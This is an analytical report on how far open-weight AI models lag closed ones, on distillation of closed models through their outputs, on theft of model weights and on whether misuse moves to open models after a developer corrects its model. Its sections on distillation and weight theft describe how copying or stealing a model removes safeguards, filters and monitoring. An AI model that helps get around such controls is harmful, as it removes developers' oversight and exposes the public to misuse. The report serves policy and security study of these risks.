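Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) uses different benchmarks for different periods, because developers train towards each popular test until all the good models do well on it. By its count, open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Raschka's index gives 130 days (about four months) for the same model. On that index, open models caught up when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On the paper's benchmarks, R1 fell short, and an improved version closed the gap in May.

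The gap between open and closed models also varies widely by kind of work. Mozilla found that Kimi K3 led a public ranking for building web pages. In professional knowledge work, Fable 5 was ahead by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. On a test of understanding photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months. The gap isn't consistently larger or smaller in cyber than in general skills. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the closed models in cyber, while Epoch's indexes show open models further behind there.

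Contamination makes open models look better than they are. A model is contaminated when it has trained on a public benchmark's questions or close imitations of them. A comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. The comparison covered about 110 cases in which an open model first matched a closed model's earlier score. Epoch also sees signs that developers of open models train more aggressively for public tests.

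Contamination may not explain the whole difference. Researchers often run private tests on open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Developers of closed models may also have had some exposure to two of the private benchmarks, which would make their models look further ahead. All the tests of pure reasoning were private, so part of the difference may come from the subject tested.

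CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 illustrate both the problem and the difficulty of isolating it. All the figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing faults in real software | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
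| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both. These results are consistent with contamination, but GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, and hard tests separate models more clearly than easy ones whether or not the questions are secret.

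Weak elicitation pushes the estimates the other way, because it makes open models look less capable than they are. AISI did not try to find the best set-up for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, and it thinks its results probably understate the models' capabilities slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt recommended by Z.ai. Misusers can go further than either institute did, for instance by retraining a model on the kind of attack they plan.

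Extra computation can matter even more. In the Lyptus tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when allowed to process two million tokens (pieces of text), and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million. The best models' task length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the larger allowance equalled about ten months of progress. If open models benefit as much, an attacker willing to pay for longer runs could make up a lag of 5.7 months without waiting for a new model. AISI's short tasks showed no such effect, since the open models were still most comparable to the same closed models when AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens.

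### No measurement in biology

No comparable estimate seems to exist for biological weapons, although they are among the harms that governments fear most. AISI's results cover only cyber skills, and AISI warns against applying them to other fields. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so the test measures safeguards rather than capability.

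The closest evidence on capability comes from science exams. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, which includes biology. This suggests that open models are close behind in textbook knowledge. But the exam can't be used to estimate the lag well, because all the leading models score above 90% and it doesn't test whether a model can help someone through months of laboratory work. Open models could match closed ones on the exam and still have a long lag in that kind of help.

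### Models that the public cannot use

Most of these estimates compare models available outside the companies that built them, but closed developers often have stronger ones internally. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Companies also withhold some models altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Open developers are therefore further behind what the leading companies can build than the published lags suggest.

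These hidden months do not add to the value of a correction. Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0 and releases it on day 114, and an open model matches it on day 234. The lag from the end of training is 234 days, but a correction can protect the public for at most 120, because nobody outside the company had access before day 114. If the company had released the model on day 0 and the open model had still arrived on day 234, a correction could have protected people for longer, but they would also have faced the danger for longer. Holding a model back therefore makes people safer, even though it shortens the period in which a correction can protect them.

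An early release might also help open developers catch up sooner, since they could study the model and train on its outputs. A company can let defenders work with the model privately in the months before release, which lengthens their head start but doesn't change the lag after release.

### What would lengthen or shorten the lag

The lag tends to grow when a closed developer finds a new way to make models more capable. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with such an advance, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. Mythos Preview was a large advance of this type in cyber skills, and Epoch put it about seven months ahead of the trend in closed models. If open developers followed the old trend four months behind, they would take eleven months to match it. AISI likewise says that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict when open models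 will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The lag also depends on a few companies choosing to publish their weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model on Raschka's index in December 2026, was 175 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the lag on that index would be closer to six months than to two, though another American company could shorten it again by releasing a stronger open model.

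Open models catch up faster when developers can improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the two models have the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training", the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. Training on closed models' outputs can also shorten the lag.

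Measurements conflict on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's cyber tests show it shrinking since 2025. Epoch's general index shows it rising slightly, from three months to four, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks shows it growing since January 2025. Cloutier and colleagues argue that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new period, but they have data for only three periods. Mozilla estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, but a simplified fit to past data seems too weak a basis for that conclusion. Because the evidence is mixed, assuming a lag about as long as recent ones is safer than projecting any of these trends.

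### Which figure to use

Four months is a reasonable central estimate of the lag for misuse that depends on ordinary writing and programming, such as fraudulent messages or simple malware, and two months is a cautious lower estimate. Public benchmarks test similar skills, so the short lags they show are more believable here than for harder work. Existing open models can already do many of these tasks, and for those there is no lag.

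For cyber misuse, the estimate of how far open models trail closed ones should depend on the task. Four months fits individual skills, such as finding a flaw or writing one part of an attack, because AISI and CAISI agree on it. Six to seven months is better supported for long attacks that a model carries out largely by itself, though open models may occasionally succeed sooner. Neither figure suits a capability that appears in a sudden jump, for which the best starting estimate is the time that has already passed without an open equivalent, plus some allowance for further waiting.

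Any single figure for the lag in biology would be a guess. Most estimates of the general lag fall between four and ten months, but the lag in biology could fall outside that range. The lower end makes more sense for knowledge a model can recite, and the upper end for help with laboratory work, which is more like private tests of unfamiliar problems than public exams.

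## Copying a closed model through its outputs

The developer of an open model can put questions to a stronger closed model and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. This may shorten the open-closed lag, and therefore how long a correction protects people. Distillation also creates a problem that a longer lag wouldn't solve, because a closed developer can change its model but can't take back answers that someone has already saved.

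### How distillation works

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A typical project goes like this:

1. The student's developer gathers prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as programming problems.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's worked reasoning if it can get it.
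3. It throws out poor answers, for example programs that don't run.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time.
5. It lets the student practise on similar tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed, which is called reinforcement learning.

In step 4, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigns probability p to the token the teacher wrote, the penalty is −ln p, which is 2.3 for a probability of 10% and 0.1 for 90%. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, which makes the student increasingly likely to write what the teacher would have written.

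In its original, stricter sense, distillation trains the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this through an API because it doesn't give them the information they need. They have to work from the teacher's finished text instead. They can also have the teacher write new exercises, grade the student's attempts or clean up other training data.

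Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the leading companies' terms of service have long forbidden.

### What a student learns

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports an early experiment that trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little on tests of tasks that the training answers didn't cover well. They had picked up ChatGPT's style and format without much of its knowledge. These models were far smaller than today's leading open models and weren't trained on long worked reasoning, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

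Copying became more effective when the outputs included worked reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models that were trained on about 800,000 of R1's outputs. Size here means the number of weights a model uses at a time, and the scores are percentages.

| Model | Size | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
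|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student still solved most of the easier mathematics problems, but on the four-choice science questions it scored only somewhat above the 25% expected from guessing. This is probably because the Qwen models could already do much of the easier mathematics and only had to learn to work through it at length, whereas a small model has little room to store new facts. Epoch AI notes a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse than the full-sized ones on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

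A student that can nearly perform a skill therefore has the most to gain. For a difficult new skill, the teacher's answers are only a start. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A competitor could start by training on the American models' answers, but would then face a long process of generating and filtering more data and running reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power. For this reason Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as companies do more reinforcement learning.

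The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and some teachers make a student worse. Lambert reports that teams building fully open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

A student model can also outperform its teacher. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes a private test with ten hacking scenarios, in which a model had to find and exploit flaws that Lebovic's team had discovered in real systems. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which was allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus. The flaws weren't public, so Z.ai could hardly have trained for the test. However, ten scenarios are a small sample, and newer closed models still beat GLM-5.1. If GLM-5.1 did learn from Opus, it must also have learned a good deal in some other way, since copying alone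 doesn't explain its better result.

### The accusations and the replies

In a memo sent to the US House of Representatives' committee on China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies by distilling their models. OpenAI also said it had detected new methods for getting around its defences (Taipei Times, 2026).

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It said it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific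 researchers and matched data from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior staff.

This is fairly detailed evidence that the companies collected Claude's outputs, although outsiders can't check Anthropic's records. It is much weaker evidence of how much the outputs improved their models. Interconnects estimates that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had almost no effect. The Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges might contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model. For comparison, one of the datasets of example answers used to train Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens.

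In a White House memorandum on April 23, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign organisations "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to work with American companies against it, as reported in PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Kratsios wrote that the copies appear comparable to the originals only on selected benchmarks and don't match their full performance. Lebovic made the hacking comparison in reply to this claim, and it is a good counterexample, at least for one skill. Kratsios also warned that distillation lets foreign developers strip out security protections, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

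In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. By September, Anthropic was reporting five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). The increase since February may partly reflect better detection.

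The most disputed accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On July 21, Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of corporate business, denied that the model was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new design. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, adds that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who had attacked Kimi K3's open release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance. On July 22, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, but Chow noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3. China rejected the charge and said its AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

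Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to the accusation by joking that Moonshot must have trained a new model in 15 days, since Fable became public on July 1 and Kimi K3 on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him along with researchers who found the accusation unjustified. Anthropic had in fact first released Fable on June 9 and withdrawn it three days later, so Moonshot could have had about 17 days of access, spread over five weeks, which is still very little time. Lambert also thinks Fable probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because training on a teacher model's answers comes early in a long process.

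In September, three US security agencies nevertheless wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable data to train Kimi K3. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), also has problems with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out that January.

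The agencies also name several older Claude models as sources for Moonshot's work. This claim is more plausible because it fits the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, five months before Kimi K3 came out, and because Xian's argument doesn't apply to it.

### How much time distillation saves

There appears to be no public measurement of how many months distillation cuts from the lag between open and closed models. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that it makes development "significantly shorter" and describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. But counts of accounts and exchanges can't establish this, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's quantify the role of distillation in China's AI industry.

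In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI thinks distillation could let smaller companies like these get close to the best models' broad abilities with several times less computing power than they would otherwise need, though probably not ten times less. This is the nearest thing to an estimate, but Epoch AI calls the evidence weak. Olmo 3, for example, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method and can't explain the whole result. Savings on a narrow skill can be much larger.

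The time a developer saves by training on a closed model's answers depends on which stage of development they shorten, as well as on how much computing power they save. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer needs three months for experiments, three for the main training run and three for reinforcement learning. If the closed model's answers cut the last stage to one month, the new model arrives two months sooner. If the developer is short of chips for the main run and the answers don't help there, most of the nine months remain.

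Several writers think Chinese developers would manage without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that outputs from the best models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but argues that losing them would not slow the Chinese companies much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt the independent companies more than the big technology firms, which have plenty of their own data. These are informed opinions, but no one has tested them by cutting off a developer's access.

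This uncertainty is less of a problem for estimating the value of a correction, because the measured lags of four to seven months already include whatever time distillation saves. Companies were distilling when researchers measured those lags, so subtracting more time for distillation would count the same effect twice. No one knows how much longer the lag would be if closed developers could stop it.

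### What a correction can't take back

Copying can begin almost as soon as a model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Developers often need much longer than a day to discover a danger, so a copier may have saved weeks or months of answers before the developer corrects the model.

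A correction still limits what the copier can collect afterwards. Suppose a copier wants 800,000 answers, the number DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's outputs, and saves 20,000 a day, so that it needs 40 days. If the developer blocks the dangerous skill on day 10, the copier has only a quarter of the answers it wanted. By day 90, it would already have them all. Copying a narrow skill might take far fewer answers, which would leave the developer even less time.

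The copier also has to ask about the skills it wants to copy. Training a model on answers about web design won't teach it to attack a power station. But some dangerous skills are close to useful ones, and a company that wants its model to repair software will naturally collect answers that explain how to find software flaws.

Safeguards that work from the first day have an advantage over those added later. If a filter blocks dangerous answers while a copier is collecting, they never enter the student's training data. A developer can also release a powerful model only to selected customers, which Epoch AI expects to make distillation harder. If a developer notices a copier in time, it can spoil the rest of the data. The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, although honest customers mistaken for copiers would get worse answers without knowing it.

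Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. If the developer of a distilled model publishes its weights, anyone can use whatever dangerous skills it learned.

### Did filters keep attack skills out of Kimi K3?

Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on general tests but was far behind them at building the most serious browser attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests filtering may be why. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, the data would have contained few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block them. The British and American testers switched off such safeguards on the closed models, so they measured skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied through the public service. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting,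 so reluctance doesn't explain its low scores.

This is a hypothesis, and it depends on the disputed claim that Kimi K3 got much of its knowledge from Claude. Even if it did, there is a simpler explanation than filtering for the same gap in Kimi K3's skills, which is that the Claude models it was trained on may not have been able to build such attacks themselves. Timing suggests that these were mostly older models, and in CAISI's tests even Opus 4.8 did only a little better on the browser benchmark than Kimi K3 did in the later joint test.

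Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests another cause. He writes in his *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 seems brittle in a way that "smells" of tuning to popular benchmarks. Such a model would do worse on any unfamiliar and difficult task, whether or not a filter had blocked it.

Comparisons with other skills and models don't support the filtering explanation either. On Epoch AI's indexes, open models are further behind in cyber skills than in general capability, as we would expect if filtering held them back. But they are about as far behind in understanding photos of furniture assembly, a subject on which nobody filters answers. Z.ai's models fit the hypothesis even less well. The US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling Claude and GPT-5.5, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the closed models in cyber skills than in general capability. GLM-5.1 also beat the model it was allegedly distilled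 from in Lebovic's hacking test.

Researchers could settle the general question by training two copies of the same student model on a strong teacher's answers, leaving the attack-related ones out of one copy's data, and comparing the results. The difference might be small if related but harmless answers teach much of the same skill. It might also shrink with further reinforcement learning, which suits hacking well because a computer can check whether an attack worked, without any teacher.

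Filtering a model's outputs from the start is therefore worth doing, but it may not keep a dangerous skill out of open models for long. It also doesn't protect against theft of the weights, which still contain the skills the filter blocks.

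## Theft of the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights immediately has the same model, including every skill that the developer's filters block. An open developer trying to catch up has to spend months building a different model, which may still lack a skill that someone wants to misuse. Kimi K3, for example, lacked the skill to carry out the most serious browser attacks.

The thief also escapes the developer's control, just as someone who downloads an open model does, and the developer can't correct the stolen copy. Anthropic built its May 2025 security standard around the weights for this reason. Losing monitoring matters as much as losing filters, because developers discover misuse through monitoring. If the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic detected in September 2025 had been running a stolen copy of Claude, Anthropic could not have seen its activity and would have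 had no accounts to ban.

Withdrawing a model doesn't remove the risk of theft. Someone can steal the weights as long as the developer keeps them, and the same is true of a model that was never released. But a stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, so when the developer builds a better model, the thief has to steal again or improve the old one to keep up.

### Secret theft and public leaks

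A state intelligence agency that stole a model would probably keep it secret, since publishing the weights would give rivals the model and reveal the break-in. The developer's corrections would be useless against that agency but would still work against everyone else. A criminal group might also keep its copy private, or sell it to a few others.

If someone puts the stolen weights online, the public has a model as capable as the closed one that same day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

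Even then, not everyone could run the model. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. But running a large model takes a lot of hardware. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so most people would usually use a model of that size through a hosting company. Reputable hosts would have legal reasons to refuse stolen weights. An ordinary criminal might therefore find a leaked closed model harder to use than an official open release of the same size, though a state would not have this difficulty.

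A secret theft can also help open models catch up. A company that obtained the weights could distill the stolen model into a new one, without account limits or filters, and then publish the new model. Outsiders would see the lag shorten without knowing why.

### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

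| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Access controls and ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of defence |
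| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in use; eight independent layers |

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. This is a serious problem for a company that sells access to its model online, because the company can't keep every copy of the weights offline.

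The experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, but others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

In May 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres at the highest security level. Two months later, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked protecting weights from the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Some developers may not have reached SL2. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by Far.ai, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, but expected this to become less common.

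Guarding the weights doesn't protect the methods used to produce them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level approach to these methods, which are harder to contain because an employee can share some of them in a short conversation. A competitor who learns a method still has to train a model, so the theft may shorten the lag but doesn't end it at once.

### Which attackers developers plan to stop

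When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced a security standard with more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

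The standard also excludes employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Earlier that month, Anthropic had widened this exclusion, which previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It therefore resembles RAND's SL3 for outside attackers but falls short of it for insiders.

Some of the controls make theft by insiders harder. An employee who needs the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which would give security staff time to notice the traffic. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

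Anthropic justified leaving out the strongest attackers by saying that the model would probably not add much to the harm they could already do. That was more plausible for a 2025 model than it is for later ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends industry-wide security at roughly SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research.

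But Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching SL4 unilaterally. For the weapons threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as those it had in May 2025. For automated research, it promises "moonshot" projects to find better defences against the best-resourced attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has argued that if it paused alone, less responsible companies could take the lead. This argument is less persuasive for theft than for other risks, because a state that can steal a company's weights may also gain its lead.

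RAND designed SL4 to stop most of the operations that leading state hackers carry out routinely, but stopping a government that made stealing a particular model one of its top priorities would require SL5.

Other developers' commitments vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that plans to make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors", but only once it sees evidence that its models are proficient at specified dangerous tasks. OpenAI's framework requires security controls for models with "High" capabilities. At the "Critical" level, development must halt until the controls meet a stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues, who summarise these policies, add that some developers have made no public security commitments. They also warn that private companies lack the classified information about attackers that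 governments have.

### Leaks and break-ins so far

RAND counted at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. Meta had already given copies to approved researchers, and Mistral had given one to an early customer. These leaks show the danger of sharing weights outside the company, but they are little evidence of how well a company can guard weights it keeps to itself.

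As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. None appears to have come to light since, although outsiders have gained other kinds of access. In April 2026, members of a group on the chat platform Discord used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through the systems of one of Anthropic's suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor, and that the group still had access about two weeks after the model's announcement but had not used it for cyberattacks. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic was investigating the breach and that there was no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could cut off the group's access after finding the route, which it could not have done with a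 stolen copy.

Anthropic also exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents the same year through a misconfigured publishing system, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. The leak revealed that an unreleased model existed but did not include its weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is fairly good evidence that public leaks of guarded weights are rare, because people would soon notice a leading closed model that anyone could download. But it is poor evidence about secret theft, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled intruders also often go undetected in a system for years.

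### How much of the lag a leak takes away

A simple formula shows how the risk of a public leak reduces the time before a capability becomes generally available. Suppose that someone puts the weights online in any given month with probability p, and that an open model would otherwise catch up after L months. If a leak takes effect at the end of the month, the capability is certain to stay out of general reach for the first month. It stays out of reach in the second month with probability 1 − p, in the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Adding up all L months gives the expected time before general availability:

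T = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(L−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^L) / p

At p = 2%, a lag of 6 months gives an expected 5.7 months, and a lag of 24 months gives 19.2. The risk of a leak takes away about 5% of the shorter lag and 20% of the longer one. The pattern is the same for other values of p.

| Monthly chance of a leak | Expected months out of a 6-month lag | Share lost | Expected months out of a 24-month lag | Share lost |
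|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 2% | 21.4 | 11% |
| 2% | 5.7 | 5% | 19.2 | 20% |
| 5% | 5.3 | 12% | 14.2 | 41% |

The share lost is smaller for a short lag because a leak has less time to happen. At 2% a month, the chance of a leak is about 11% over six months and 38% over two years. If a leak happens, it comes on average near the middle of the lag and so removes about half of it. When leaks are unlikely, the share lost is therefore roughly p(L − 1)/2, where p is the monthly chance of a leak and L is the lag in months, so doubling the lag about doubles the share.

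Because open models are only months behind, better protection against public leaks adds little to the value of a correction. That protection would add much more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights and the lag grew to two years.

The 2% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real chance. It may be too high for the past few years. If four companies had each guarded a leading model for three years at that risk, we would expect about three public leaks, with only a 5% chance of none. The risk could be greater in future, because attackers have better AI tools and the models are becoming more valuable to steal. The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every month and includes only the months after release, although someone could steal and publish the weights before then.

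It leaves out secret theft, which may be its most important omission where states are concerned. States are the attackers that developers are least able to stop, and they can afford the hardware to run a stolen model. If a state already has a copy when the developer corrects the model, the correction gives no protection against that state, however long open models take to catch up. A 30% chance of such a theft would cut the developer's expected protection against that state by 30%. The developer might never learn of the theft, but its correction would still work against criminals who had no copy.

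## Whether misuse moves to open models after a correction

A correction can go on preventing harm after parity if some of the people it blocked never take up the open model. The switching share, s, is the fraction of a blocked harm that reappears through open-weight models after parity:

s = harm that reappears through open models ÷ harm that the correction blocks

Here, s is the share of the blocked harm that moves to an open model once one has caught up. The correction then still prevents 70% of the harm if s is 30%, but none if s is 100%. We can estimate s by multiplying the proportion of blocked people who try an open model, the proportion of those who get it to work, and the damage they do relative to what the closed model would have allowed. With invented numbers, if 60% try, half of them succeed, and each does 70% as much damage, then s = 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21%. The relative damage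 can exceed 100%, because nobody can ban the user of a private copy partway through an attack.

Some blocked people will instead open a new account or try another company's closed model. This also makes a correction less valuable, but they can do it before open models reach parity, so the switching share excludes them.

### Price and hardware

AISI compared the costs of open and closed models at their developers' advertised prices. A 100-million-token attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

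For a gang that hopes to extort a large company, saving $39 per attempt hardly matters. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs far less per run, but it did poorly on the network, so a successful break-in might not be cheap. Low prices matter more to someone who attacks many small targets, since 1,000 runs would cost $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with DeepSeek. An attacker with a stolen key to a closed model pays nothing. Price alone is therefore a weak reason to switch, but it is no obstacle either. In an experiment with Firefox, Epoch AI got working exploits from GLM-5.3 for roughly $1,000 each.

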